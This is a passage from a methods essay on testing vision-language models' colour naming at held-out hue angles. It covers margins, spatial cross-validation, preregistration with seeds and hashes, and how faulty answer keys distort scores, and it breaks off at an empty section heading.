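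The overestimate grew by about a quarter of a point for each extra point that a decoder scored on familiar images, so part of the apparent progress from one decoder to the next was not real. The overestimate also varied by category and was about 2 points for human faces but nearly 8 for artificial objects. It was generally largest for the hardest categories, which made the categories look more alike in difficulty than they were.

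These figures don't carry over to colour naming, because a decoder learns from its training recordings and a vision-language model learns nothing from calibration. Kilgallen and colleagues' recommendation to keep all recordings of an image on the same side of the split still applies, and the equivalent for colour is to keep all images of an angle together. They also warn that properties of the stimuli can repeat even when the stimuli do not. Colours at 128° and 130° are an extreme case, since the angle is new but the colour is nearly the same.

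The choice of held-out unit also affects how much evidence a study has. Frontera Del Valle's comparison of colour words with hue angles uses 519 pairs of answers but only 24 held-out angles. Answers at the same angle probably resemble each other, so the study has much less evidence for a claim about the colour wheel than 519 independent trials would.

### Larger units

Holding out hue angles is easy, and the experimenter can control everything else in the image. But it only tests whether the model handles other hues of the same lightness and strength, in the same plain squares. Supporting a broader claim requires holding out a larger unit than an angle.

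The experimenter could hold out a whole category, for example by leaving every green angle out of calibration. The way calibration chose stimuli could not then explain the model's success on greens. But calibration also supplies the answer words, so the experimenter would have to take a word for green from a standard list, and section 1 showed how badly such lists can fit. The experimenter could avoid names by asking which of two squares is closer in colour to a third. That would test whether the model can compare hues, though it might do this well and still name them badly.

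Changing a colour's lightness tests whether the model still recognises its hue. But the colour's name can change too, as with pink and red in section 1, or with dark orange, which people usually call brown. The experimenter therefore needs to calibrate the words again at each new lightness, unless the task is to match hues across lightness levels. Screens also can't show every hue equally strongly at every lightness, so they may have to use weaker colours or leave some hues out.

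Natural images change far more, including the lighting, the texture and the object itself. Success is convincing in that so much is new, but a model may answer "yellow" only because it recognised a banana. Failure is also ambiguous, since the model may have answered for the wrong object. Testing unusually coloured objects helps with the first problem, and separately checking that the model can find the object helps with the second.

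Frontera Del Valle used photographs only to test location. The model had to identify which of nine parts of the picture contained an object. With English names for the nine positions, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 70.8% on synthetic images and 68.5% on photographs. With pixel coordinates, it scored 42.5% and 20.0%. The synthetic and photographic tests differ in more than the type of image, so the photographs may not explain the whole drop. Still, accuracy hardly changed with English names and fell by about half with coordinates, so an experimenter who tested only English names on photographs would have missed that the gap between the two conditions was much wider on photographs.

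### New viewpoints in human vision

Psychologists had much the same problem choosing test stimuli when they studied how people recognise objects from different viewpoints. One theory was that the brain stores a three-dimensional model of each object. Another was that it stores a few two-dimensional views and matches new images to them. Under both theories, people could recognise an object equally well from every familiar viewpoint, so the researchers needed to test unfamiliar ones.

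*How are three-dimensional objects represented in the brain?* (Bülthoff, Edelman and Tarr, 1994) describes an experiment by Tarr and Pinker in which people learned to name new objects. At first, people took longer to name an object the further its viewpoint was from the one they had learned. With long practice they became about equally fast at all the practised viewpoints, as if they had a model that worked from any side. When the researchers then introduced viewpoints nobody had practised, naming times rose again with distance from the nearest familiar view, which favours the explanation that people had stored separate views of each object.

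Bülthoff and Edelman (1992), in *Psychophysical support for a two-dimensional view interpolation theory of object recognition*, looked at the kind of new viewpoint as well as its distance. In their main generalisation experiment, people first saw a computer-generated object from two viewpoints 75° apart, with the camera swinging 15° either way around each. They then saw single still images and had to say whether each showed that object or a similar one. There were three types of test view:

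- Interpolated views lay on the 75° arc between the two training views.
- Extrapolated views lay on the remaining 285° of the same circle.
- Orthogonal views lay on a circle at right angles to it, through one of the training views.

If people use a full three-dimensional model, they should make few errors on all three types of test view. If the brain adds stored views together in different proportions, they should do well anywhere on the training circle and poorly off it. If they interpolate between stored views, they should do best between the two training views and worse as the test view moves away.

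| Test views | Training views on a horizontal circle | Training views on a vertical circle |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolated | 9.4% | 17.9% |
| Extrapolated | 17.8% | 35.1% |
| Orthogonal | 26.9% | 21.7% |

Errors were lowest between the training views in both arrangements, which fits interpolation best. A researcher who had tested only interpolated views on the horizontal circle would have seen an error rate below 10% and might well have concluded that people use a three-dimensional model.

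The second column also shows why one margin in degrees may not suit every direction. When the training circle was vertical, the extrapolated views became harder than the orthogonal ones. In both arrangements, people handled horizontal changes of viewpoint better than vertical ones, and Bülthoff and colleagues say an interpolation model can reproduce this by weighting the two directions differently. The margin for hue may also need to vary, since 15° could be a small change for a model in one part of the colour wheel and a large one in another.

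The study's held-out angles are most like the interpolated views, because each lies between two anchors and within 19° of one of them. Angles in the long stretch between green and blue, which the rule never reaches, would be most like extrapolated views, and a change of lightness would be most like an orthogonal one.

This limits what success at the held-out angles can show. *Renewing the respect for similarity* explains that a few stored views of an object are usually enough to interpolate the rest, because its appearance changes smoothly as it turns. Hue also changes smoothly around the colour wheel. A system that stored only six colours and picked the most similar one would choose the nearest anchor at all 96 candidate angles, provided its measure of similarity followed the wheel. Held-out success would rule out a model that knows six colours and guesses elsewhere, but not this system.

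Harder test views would not necessarily show whether an observer uses stored views or explicit three-dimensional models, either. *View Based Methods can achieve Bayes-Optimal 3D Recognition* (2007) argues mathematically that an observer using only similarities to stored views can match the best possible error rate of one with explicit three-dimensional models. Results also depend on the objects tested. According to *The viewpoint complexity of an object recognition task* (Tjan and Legge, 1998), viewpoint made no difference in experiments with line drawings of simple solid parts, but it did in experiments with wire shapes, synthetic animals and faces. Generalising from one set of test items is therefore risky, even when all of them are new.

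### How wide the margin should be

A margin is wide enough when the response at one stimulus no longer helps to predict the response at the other. To estimate this distance from calibration data, the experimenter takes every pair of angles separated by each distance on the grid (5°, 10°, 15° and so on) and calculates the share of pairs in which the model gave both angles the same name. This share will start high and fall as the distance grows. Once it reaches the share for randomly chosen pairs, the names are no longer positively correlated, and that distance is a sensible margin.

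With colour names, the width of the categories limits how far a test stimulus can be from the anchors. Suppose a wheel has six names, each covering exactly 60° with its anchor in the middle. Two angles d degrees apart share a name with probability 1 − d/60, for d up to 60, which gives 83% at 10° and 67% at 20°. Randomly chosen pairs share a name one time in six, and the probability falls to that level at 50°. But an angle 50° from one anchor is in the next category, only 10° from that category's anchor. No angle on this wheel is more than 30° from its nearest anchor, so requiring a 50° margin from every anchor would exclude every angle.

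Qwen3-VL-4B's anchors are unevenly spaced, and wider margins push the test into one part of the wheel.

| Minimum distance from every anchor | Off-grid angles left | Number of those between green and blue |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 192 | 64 |
| 20° | 96 | 48 |
| 30° | 36 | 32 |
| 40° | 16 | 16 |
| 50° | 0 | 0 |

At 30° nearly all the remaining angles lie between green and blue, a range this model does not name consistently. A low score there could mean that the model represents hue only near the anchors, or only that none of the six words fits.

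With a 5° calibration grid, a whole-degree angle can be at most 2° from the nearest calibration stimulus. An experimenter who wants a larger margin has to plan for it before calibration, for example by using a 15° grid, which allows up to 7°. But a coarser grid shows less exactly where each run of names begins and ends.

### The dispute over spatial margins

Ecologists have argued for years about whether wide margins give the right answer. They measure something at a limited number of places, train a model to predict it from satellite and climate data, and use the model to fill in a map. They often estimate the map's accuracy by cross-validation, repeatedly leaving out some measurements, training on the rest and predicting the ones left out. A measurement left out at random usually has close neighbours in the training data, and nearby places tend to be alike.

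Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, show how much those neighbours can help. They used forest inventories of 11.8 million trees in central Africa to predict the weight of living vegetation per hectare. They measured success by R², here the squared correlation between predicted and observed values, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none.

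With ordinary random cross-validation, R² was 0.53. When the researchers left out whole clusters of neighbouring places, it fell to 0.14. They then left out one place at a time, together with all the training data within a certain radius, and increased that radius in steps of 10 km. R² was 0.50 with no buffer, about 0.15 at 50 km and practically zero beyond 100 km. This agrees fairly well with a direct measurement of the vegetation, which stayed correlated up to about 120 km. A model given only each place's coordinates did about as well as the original model, which used satellite and climate data, so the original had probably learned where places were more than what made their forests heavy.

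Removing all training data within the buffer around a test location can also remove every example of that location's climate or terrain, and the model then fails because the conditions are new to it. Ploton and colleagues therefore discarded any test location whose conditions fell outside the range of the remaining training data. Wide margins on the colour wheel cause the same problem for the hues between green and blue. An experimenter could also drop those hues from the test, but the claim about hue would then have to exclude them.

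No margin is standard, even for forests. *LiDAR-based reference aboveground biomass maps for tropical forests of South Asia and Central Africa* used a buffer of 100 metres, because its maps were much more detailed and its researchers expected only weak correlation at that scale. *Global patterns of vascular plant alpha diversity* divided the world into blocks 2,320 km wide, the average distance over which its predictors stayed correlated.

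Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) reject spatial cross-validation altogether in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. Ordinary cross-validation overestimated a map's accuracy when the measurements were clustered, and some spatial methods severely underestimated it, according to the summary of their results in *Challenges in data-based geospatial modeling for environmental research and practice* (2023). They recommend testing the map on a probability sample, in which every place on the map has a known chance of selection. The average accuracy over such a sample is an unbiased estimate of the whole map's accuracy, however strongly neighbouring places are correlated.

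The objection makes sense because a map's users want to know its accuracy over the whole area. If most of the area is within 10 km of a measurement, testing the model 100 km from its data measures its accuracy in a situation that rarely arises. But the figure of 0.53 is still probably too high, because Ploton and colleagues' measurements came in dense clusters with large gaps between them, and Wadoux and colleagues also found ordinary cross-validation too optimistic for data like that. The spatial results still show that the model predicts badly far from its data, though 0.14 is not necessarily the accuracy of the whole map.

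Later work has mostly tried to make the test resemble the way people will use the map. In *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (2022), de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, who include several of the original critics, suggest giving less weight to densely sampled areas. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models in R* (2024) describes a method that chooses training and test data so that the distances between the two sets match the distances between the map's locations and the measurements. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches for models of spatially structured data* (2023) defends spatial methods for samples like the ones it simulated, but accepts that they can underestimate a map's accuracy. In May 2026, Nowosad, Meyer and colleagues wrote that researchers agree a probability sample is best but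 still disagree about what to do without one.

Matching distances may not be enough for stimuli chosen by response. Anchors, for example, are a preferential sample of the colour wheel, meaning one that favours certain kinds of location. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) tested several methods on random, clustered and preferential samples. Methods that corrected only for distance removed the bias for clustered samples but not for preferential ones. The methods that stayed nearly unbiased on all three kinds of sample used both a buffer and weights that made the test locations resemble the map in other ways as well as distance.

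Colours are easier to sample than forests, because a program can produce any angle with almost no effort. The experimenter can therefore take the probability sample that both sides of the dispute would prefer, for example by drawing the same number of angles at random, say 32, from each of the three groups of 96. Since the groups are equal in size, the plain average of the 96 results estimates the score over all 288 off-grid angles. These are never more than 2° from a grid angle, so the estimate should be close to the score for the whole wheel. The test angles lie close to calibration angles, but that doesn't matter for this purpose, because the draw doesn't favour angles the model found easy.

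The experimenter can use the same data to address Ploton and colleagues' question about distance, by plotting the score against distance from the nearest anchor, in narrower bands if there are enough angles, and seeing how quickly it falls. If the model represents only the anchors, the score should drop a short distance from them, and not just near the boundaries between names. For the group furthest from the anchors, the answer key must also allow for colours that none of the model's words describes well.

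## Fixing the generator before seeing results

An experimenter can follow every step of the previous section and still end up with a test that favors the result they want. The study's margin rule leaves 96 candidate angles, and there are more than 10²² ways to choose 24 of them. Someone who doesn't like the score from one set can draw another, widen the margin, or find a reason to drop three angles that lower the score. All of these sets are held out, but an experimenter who reports only the best score has again used the model's responses to select the stimuli.

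### How much the best of several draws gains

Suppose the model's true accuracy is 84% and each test has 173 independent trials, the number held out in the running example. The standard error, or typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 173), about 2.8 points. The best of ten equally difficult draws scores about 1.5 standard errors above the true accuracy on average, so the experimenter would report about 88%, 4 points too high. The average overestimate is 1.6 points with two draws and about 7 with a hundred.

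The gain could well be larger, because the 173 trials cover only 24 angles. If the model always gave the same answer at the same angle, the test would have only 24 independent results, and the best of ten draws would score about 10 points too high. Trying several margins can increase the gain further, since angles near the anchors are probably easier. The gain is smaller when the test sets share most of their angles.

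Researchers have measured similar gains elsewhere by varying the seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports that, among image classifiers trained with 10,000 different seeds, the best scored almost 2 points above the worst. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) covers 1,965 datasets and measures success by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Reporting the best of five seeds raised the AUC of random forests by 0.012, and reporting the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. Logistic regression gained nothing, because the seed did not affect its training.

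In the colour experiment, the model decodes greedily, so the seed matters only through the choice of stimuli. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) is closer to that case, because it reports experiments repeated with three different seeds for the split into training and test data. The measured rates changed with the test set, but the difference between two methods on the same test set varied by at most 3.9 points from seed to seed. The same should be broadly true of colour, where a lucky draw of stimuli could turn 80% into 84% but could hardly produce the 30-point difference between colour words and hue angles.

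### What to fix, and in what order

A pre-committed generator prevents this if the experimenter makes every decision that could affect the score before seeing a test response. Later decisions depend on earlier ones, so the order is:

1. The population, because it determines what the score is an estimate of.
2. The margin rule, including how many angles to draw at each distance.
3. The seed, or a rule for obtaining it.
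4. The number of items, so that nobody can stop when the score looks good.
5. The answer key.
6. The exclusions, including what happens to unreadable answers.
7. The main comparison, so that nobody can choose the most impressive one afterwards.
8. The failure conditions, meaning the results that would count against the claim and those that would make the test uninterpretable.
9. The code.
10. The data.

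The code comes after the plan because a plan written from finished code tends to describe whatever the code does, including its mistakes. When the plan is written first, a mistake in the code shows up as a mismatch between the two.

It helps to fix more than the text of the plan. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) listed the system, the commands for every baseline, the data files, the scorer and the hypotheses in one file before producing any output on the test. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) also saved the held-out data itself. Saving the data is worth doing for colours too, because a software update can change which angles a seed produces.

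Failure conditions are the easiest part to leave vague. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) set numerical bounds for its main claims and wrote the replacement text for each possible failure in advance, then evaluated the test data once.

The short example below is for a hue experiment with Qwen3-VL-4B's six anchors and uses the sampling plan from the end of the previous section.

> - Population: the 288 whole-degree hue angles on the calibration wheel that are not multiples of 5.
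> - Margin rule: we group the angles by circular distance from the nearest anchor (under 10°, 10° to 20°, over 20°) and draw 32 from each group.
> - Seed: the six main numbers of the UK Lotto draw of 5 December 2026, in ascending order, written with two digits each and joined into one number.
> - Number of items: four images per angle, 384 in all. We show the model each image once in each answer format.
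> - Answer key: the rule in the attached file, which uses only calibration responses.
> - Exclusions: none. We count unreadable answers as wrong and report how many there were.
> - Main comparison: accuracy with colour words minus accuracy with hue angles, averaged over all 96 angles. We compute the 95% interval by resampling angles, not single trials.
> - Failure conditions: if accuracy with colour words is below 36.7% (chance plus 20 points), we draw no conclusion from the comparison. If that accuracy is no better than chance in the group furthest from the anchors, we do not claim that the model represents hue all round the wheel.
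> - Amendments: we add them at the end with a date and state whether any test response existed at the time.

The seed comes from lottery numbers drawn after the plan becomes public, because an experimenter who picked the seed could look at the resulting angles, compare them with the calibration results and guess which set will be easy. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) describes a similar precaution in a randomised experiment, where the researchers timestamped the plan before generating the random numbers that assigned the conditions.

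### What seeds, hashes and timestamps prove

A file hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. With SHA-256, the usual method, changing a single character gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. A public timestamp is an outside party's record that a hash existed at a particular time.

| | What it proves | What it does not prove |
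|---|---|---|
| Seed | Anyone with the same code and software versions can regenerate the stimuli | That the experimenter tried no other seeds |
| File hash | A copy of the plan is identical to the original | When the experimenter wrote the plan, or that no other plans exist |
| Public timestamp | The plan existed by that time | That the experimenter had not already seen results |

Recent papers differ a good deal in how much of this they provide. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) prints a hash and a freeze time to the second, but notes that the time is recorded only in the researchers' private repository. A reader with a copy of the plan could check that nobody had altered it, but would have to trust the researchers about the date.

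*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) makes a stronger claim for a similar method. Its researchers put a hash in the plan's header and marked the version in git, which records the history of a set of files. They argue that this history would show any tampering. I think this claim is too strong. The owner of a git repository can rewrite its history and set the dates, so tampering is visible only if somebody else has kept an earlier copy.

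For *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), the researchers registered hashes with the Open Science Framework, a public registry, four times between 13 and 16 October, so readers can check that the plan existed before the later registrations. Only private records show the timing of work done between registrations and of later follow-up work.

The plan for the randomised experiment had timestamps from two independent kinds of service, and the paper explains how to recalculate the plan's hash. Three statements in the plan are now false, including the statement that it contains no results. The researchers left them in because any correction would change the hash.

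### Models that do not exist yet

Even an accurate timestamp can't show that a plan came before the results if the model was already available. An experimenter could try ten test sets, then write and timestamp a plan for the best one. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to the whole procedure and then running it on the first eligible model that a company releases afterwards. Readers can check the order of events because the release date is public.

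They tried this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, language models looked for AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, when the true share was presumably zero. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the second day should have come out lower half the time. They ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. When they moved a combination that had produced a false effect to the next model, the effect disappeared in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. In the preregistered part, it disappeared in six of seven cases.

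Some of those false effects were probably noise. The diary task used 100 pairs of days and counted 53% as a false effect, which a model guessing at random would reach about three times in ten. The method should remove lucky results as well as deliberate ones, so this isn't a flaw in it, but the percentages don't show how often a deliberately biased prompt would fail on a new model.

A colour experimenter could do the same by committing to the calibration procedure, the margin rule and the rule for writing the answer key, and then waiting for the next suitable vision-language model. The experimenter would have to define "suitable" precisely enough for an outsider to decide which models qualify. The result would apply to the new model, so this doesn't help if the claim is specifically about Qwen3-VL-4B.

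### What the running example did

Frontera Del Valle committed to the held-out rule before writing the generator, and reports recording all hypotheses, exclusions and failure conditions in a versioned plan before writing the corresponding code. The plan logs amendments with timestamps. The paper does not give a seed or explain how the author chose 24 angles from the 96 candidates.

A hash of each trial's identifier determined the order of the answer options. The order varied between trials but stayed the same across answer formats, so no format could score higher because of a more favorable order. The author did not repeat the experiment with other orders, so their effect on the absolute scores is unknown.

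The best evidence that the plan constrained the work to some degree is a prediction that failed. To test whether the model used the coordinates at all in the location test on photographs, the author put the wrong English name beside each coordinate and measured how often the model followed the coordinate instead. The paper defines readership as this rate divided by the chance rate. The author predicted that formats with higher readership would also have higher accuracy without the names, and then tried two new formats.

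| Format | Readership | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid references (A1 to C3) | 1.26 | Below 20.0% | 31.0% |
| Percentages | 1.30 | Below 20.0% | 23.0% |
| Pixel coordinates | 1.44 | Already known | 20.0% |
| Coordinates from 0 to 999 | 4.05 | Already known | 59.5% |

Both formats beat the predicted limit, and the one with lower readership did better. Percentages may have beaten it by chance, since the standard error with 200 photographs is about 3 points, but grid references beat it by too much for that. The author's explanation is that readership also depends on how strongly the model favors the competing English name. After the prediction failed, the author stopped using readership to predict accuracy and did not look for another statistic that would fit the results.

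Someone inventing a plan afterwards would have little reason to include a prediction that had failed, so this one makes the author's account more believable. Readers still couldn't check the account when the preprint appeared, because the plan was available only on request. The author promises a public release, which will let readers compare the plan with the paper, but it will show that the plan came before the results only if an outside party recorded the plan or its hash at the time. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) at least avoids the access problem by reprinting its four frozen protocols in full, with their dated amendments.

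### Two designs from November 2026

In *DiRGeo*, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) started with an exploratory result and then fixed the criteria for testing it on new images. An image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, so a sequence of images traces a path through the encoder's internal space. Ahtesham and Zhong trained small networks to learn the direction of these paths for particular kinds of change. One network learned from objects fading into a scene and another from objects sliding in from the edge.

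They then compared pairs of sequences with the same first and last image, where the object faded in or slid in between. A pair counted as a success if each network preferred the kind of sequence it had learned from. The networks succeeded in 56.5% of comparisons, against 3.5% for a simpler baseline that only points towards a common destination. Before looking at any new images, the researchers fixed three criteria:

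- The networks must succeed more often than the baseline.
- Both networks must prefer their own kind of sequence on average.
- Both must do so in at least eight of the ten sets of encoder features.

| Test | Learned networks | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Original 200 images (exploratory) | 56.5% | 3.5% |
| 200 new images, same ways of fading and sliding | 56.6% | 2.2% |
| Same new images, new ways of appearing and entering | 38.7% | 2.8% |

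The researchers made the new images with the same program, changing the seed from 42 to 2027, and did not retrain the networks. For the last row, they fixed the same criteria again before making the new sequences. Objects now appeared from the centre outwards, for example, or entered along a curve.

Both new tests met all three criteria, but the criteria were easy to meet. After an exploratory result of 56.5% against 3.5%, the networks were very likely to beat the baseline again, and the criteria set no minimum effect size. One set of features passed the last test with an average preference of 0.00003. The percentages are more informative than the verdicts. Changing the images made almost no difference, while changing how the objects appeared lowered the percentage by 18 points, so the choice of held-out unit mattered much more than the seed.

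Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, kept the test data sealed until the whole method was final. The experiment asked whether a language model's internal state, just before it chooses between two routes through a small network of rules, contains information about the route it is about to reject. Sion generated 4,800 of these puzzles for development and another 4,800 for the test, with different seeds. The procedure was:

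1. Train the probes on the development puzzles, then freeze 16 of them along with the criteria.
2. Run the language model on the test puzzles and store its internal states separately from the correct answers.
3. Check the hashes, open the test data once and calculate the result, without retraining or adjusting anything.

The main result used the 293 pairs of puzzles that remained after exclusions, such as cases where the language model chose the wrong route. The probe had to identify a step on the rejected route in both puzzles of a pair. It succeeded in 2.0% of pairs, about what guessing would give, while a baseline that used only features of the text and the model's choice succeeded in 19.5%. The plan required the probe to beat four baselines, but it beat only one, so Sion reported that the hypothesis had failed.

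The seal was a procedure with authorisations and an access log, and Sion acknowledges that it would not stop an administrator from looking. The code and protocol records are public, but reproducing the work independently also requires large data files that the archive lists only by hash.

For hue, Ahtesham and Zhong's approach is simpler and probably sufficient. An experimenter can explore freely with one seed, fix demanding criteria, and then draw new angles with a second seed. Sealing is more useful when the test data already exist while the experimenter is still adjusting the method.

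### Committing to a poor test

The main objection to preregistration is that it doesn't make a poor test good. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) recommends the practice but warns that researchers can preregister a poor proxy for what matters or an unrepresentative dataset.

In Sion's sealed test, the probe failed on the rejected route, but later checks on the development data showed that it could not reliably identify even labels printed in the puzzle, so the failure was weak evidence about the language model. A success would have been just as hard to interpret, because only two states were possible at the relevant step, one on each route, and a probe could identify the chosen state and pick the other by elimination. A control that did this was right in 81.8% of pairs, compared with 68.8% for an improved probe that looked for the rejected state directly. The running example's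 faulty answer key, which the next section examines, also came from a registered rule.

*Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) argues that preregistration can do harm by making researchers more attached to a faulty procedure or by giving a lucky guess more credit than it deserves. On this view, preregistration is useful when researchers treat the plan as fixed, which they will do only if they are confident that nothing unexpected will happen.

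Committing to a plan in advance limits the experimenter's ability to choose a result. Readers can judge the quality of the test separately, provided they can see the plan. In Sion's case, the improved probe did much better on the development data, and without a fixed verdict it would have been tempting to present that as the main finding. Because the verdict was fixed, the original failure stood and the later work remained exploratory.

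Surprises are a fair worry, but a pilot can deal with many of them. A colour experimenter can run the full test on multiples of 5°, which the specimen excludes from the final draw, and correct the prompts, scoring and answer key before committing. If a mistake still gets through, the paper can report both the registered analysis and a corrected one.

The plan can also require evidence that the test works. In a later exploratory study, Sion required the probe to identify a known state on the chosen route at least 80% of the time before interpreting a failure on the rejected route. The probe reached only 39.9% at first, so Sion treated the accompanying null result as inconclusive.

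## Deciding which answer is correct at a held-out stimulus

The model's own words supply the answer key at the anchors, but the experimenter needs another rule for an angle such as 112°.

In the running example, the correct answer at each held-out angle is the word of its nearest anchor. The question in the prompt is which of the six words the colour is closest to. At 112°, the yellow anchor (95°) is 17° away and the green anchor (145°) is 33° away, so the correct answer is "yellow".

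This key assumes that the boundary between two colour names lies midway between their anchors. Suppose two neighbouring names meet at a sharp boundary, and each anchor is in the centre of its name's range. If the first name extends w₁ degrees on either side of its anchor and the second extends w₂, the anchors are w₁ + w₂ apart. The true boundary is w₁ from the first anchor, but the key puts it at (w₁ + w₂)/2. The key is therefore wrong over a strip of this width:

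> mislabelled strip = |w₁ − w₂| / 2

For example, if yellow extended 15° each way and green 35°, the boundary would be at 110° and the midpoint at 120°. The key would mark "green" wrong at every hue between the two.

Some colour names cover a wider range of hues than others. Gomez-Villa and colleagues measured the spread in hue among colours with the same name. Green had the widest spread in every model they tested, while yellow and orange were consistently narrow. The provisional ranges in *COLIBRI Fuzzy Model* (Shamoi, Toganas and colleagues, 2025), taken from an earlier survey of people, show a similar pattern. On that paper's hue scale, which is not CIELAB's, green runs from 66 to 159 and yellow only from 35 to 65. A nearest-centre key would put the boundary near 81 and mislabel about 16 green hues as yellow.

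The held-out rule makes this problem worse for names that cover a narrow range of angles, because every test angle is 10° to 20° from an anchor. If a name extends less than 20° from its anchor, some of its test angles may belong to a neighbouring name.

### Seven wrong keys out of 24

Frontera Del Valle found that the key was wrong at seven of the 24 held-out angles. The model called those colours brown, green or blue, while the key required yellow, orange or purple. The author attributes this to the rule, which kept test angles 20° away from other retained anchors but not from names that calibration had discarded.

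That explains why brown has no anchor. On this wheel, brown presumably lies between orange at 50° and yellow at 95°, where the colour is a light tan. Every angle in that range is within 22.5° of one of those anchors, so the 40° spacing rule ruled out a brown anchor alongside them, however consistently the model used the word.

Green and blue need a different explanation, because calibration kept both (unless it also dropped a second, separate run of each). The paper doesn't list the seven angles, but the rule narrows them down. Purple's candidates on the blue side run from 291° to 299°, and the midpoint between the blue and purple anchors is 277.5°. If the model labels any of those candidates "blue", its blue extends more than 13° past the midpoint. In that case the midway assumption is the problem, and a margin around discarded names would not fix it.

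The two kinds of error also affect scoring differently. If the model chooses "green" or "blue", which are both among the six words, its answer is wrong according to the key. Because "brown" isn't one of the six words, the model has to pick a substitute for it, and both "orange" and "yellow" are defensible.

The author concludes that the model was right and the answer key was wrong. The evidence from people is less clear for brown. In *Why Some Colors Appear More Memorable Than Others*, Bae, Olkkonen and colleagues (2015) showed ten students 180 hues from a CIELAB circle. The circle's lightness of 70 and chroma of 38 almost exactly match those of the preprint's pink swatch. The students chose from eight colour words and hardly ever picked brown or red.

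People who name colours freely behave differently from people who choose from a short list. *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable* classed 93.9% of responses to a light, highly saturated yellow as yellow, but only 20.4% of responses to a darker version. Other names for the yellow samples included brown, mustard and beige. People might therefore call a tan square brown when naming freely and orange when choosing from a short list, so an answer key taken from one task may be wrong for the other.

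### What the fall from 99% to 84% can mean

The colour-word score drops from near 99% at the calibration angles to 84.4% at the held-out ones, which Frontera Del Valle attributes to the split.

The seven disputed angles make up 29.2% of the 24 angles, and the model answered 15.6% of the trials incorrectly. If each angle had about the same number of trials, every error could have occurred at those seven angles, so wrong answer keys could account for the whole drop. The paper doesn't show that they do, because it gives no separate score for those angles.

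The same arithmetic limits how often the model and the key disagreed. Even if all the errors fell at the disputed angles, the model would still have given the key's answer on about 46% of the trials at those angles (13.6% of all trials). It must often have chosen the key's word for colours it names differently, which is plausible near a boundary or where the list leaves out the model's preferred word.

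The possible scores depend on what the experimenter does with the seven angles:

| Treatment of the seven angles | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original key | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Leave the angles out | 78.0% | 100% |
| Accept the key's word or the model's own name | 84.4% | 100% |
| Accept only the model's own name | 55.2% | 86.4% |

Correcting the key as in the last row could raise the score by at most two points, and might lower it a lot. A wrong key marks some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct, and replacing it reverses both errors.

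Some of the drop is probably real. Gomez-Villa and colleagues compared six models with human colour naming, and all six agreed with it less on the full set of colours than on the prototypical ones, by 15 to 24 points. As section 1 noted, part of that difference may come from the change in the standard of comparison, and the colours also varied in lightness and saturation. Still, a 15-point drop away from the best examples would not be surprising even with a reliable answer key.

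The wording of the question may also matter, since the preprint's template uses "Which of these is it closest to?" only for held-out angles. Scores for individual angles would help most in explaining the drop. A score near 99% at the 17 undisputed angles would mean that the drop came mainly from the answer key, while a score near 80% there would mean that the model really did worse away from its anchors.

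### Whether the error favours words or numbers

Frontera Del Valle calls the faulty answer key conservative because it lowered scores in the word condition at least as much as in the numeric one. If so, the true advantage of words is at least the reported 30 points.

Consider a square at 112° that the model calls green. With words, it answers "green" and the key marks it wrong. With hue angles, the result depends on how the model chooses:

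- If it compares the angles themselves, it picks 95, which really is closer to 112 than 145 is. The key marks this correct, so the error penalises only the word condition.
- If it uses the prompt's legend as a dictionary, it names the colour green, looks up green and picks 145. The key marks this wrong, as it did with words.

The dictionary explanation fits Qwen3-VL-4B better, because without a legend the model scored only 21.8%, not far above chance. Both explanations support the author's claim. But the model could also answer sometimes "yellow" and sometimes "green" when given words, and consistently choose green's angle when given numbers. The faulty key would then lower the score more in the numeric condition. This is possible, because the arithmetic above shows that the model often chose the key's word.

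Leaving out the seven disputed angles can't reverse the result, but it could change its size considerably. Out of 519 pairs of answers, the model was right only with the word list in 175 and only with hue angles in 19. About 151 pairs should belong to the disputed angles. Even if the model was right only with the word list in all 151, the word list would still lead by 24 to 19 in the remaining pairs, an advantage of about 1 point. At the other extreme, its advantage at the undisputed angles would be about 48 points.

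The author's defence covers comparisons between formats but not between models. LLaVA-1.5-7B has no orange anchor, so its key requires "pink" at candidates from 51° to 59°, even though two other models have orange anchors at 50° and 55°. Whether that key is wrong depends on what LLaVA calls those colours. If some models have more wrong keys than others, the models' ranking could change.

### Why the test answers can't supply a new key

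If we treated the model's most common test response at each angle as the correct answer, the score would measure only how consistently the model repeats itself. For example, a model that called every square blue would score 100%.

Random guessing would also score higher. With six options and seven trials per angle, roughly the number in the running example, a random guesser's most common answer would make up 38% of its responses on average, so its score would rise from 16.7% to 38%. With one trial per angle, it would score 100%.

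Correcting the key only at angles where the model disagreed with it is also circular, though less obviously. Answers marked wrong may be rescored as correct, but nobody looks for angles where the model's answer matched a wrong key. Frontera Del Valle avoids this by keeping the registered analysis and recording the mistake in an amendment.

Calibration responses are a safer source for the correct answer because they come before the test. The nearest grid angles to 112° are 110° and 115°, each with three renders. If the model called all six green, the experimenter could record "green" as the answer for 112° in advance. Scoring against that answer tests whether the model uses its names consistently in a new scene, but not whether the names are right, since a model that always called this colour purple would also pass.

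### Other ways to write the key

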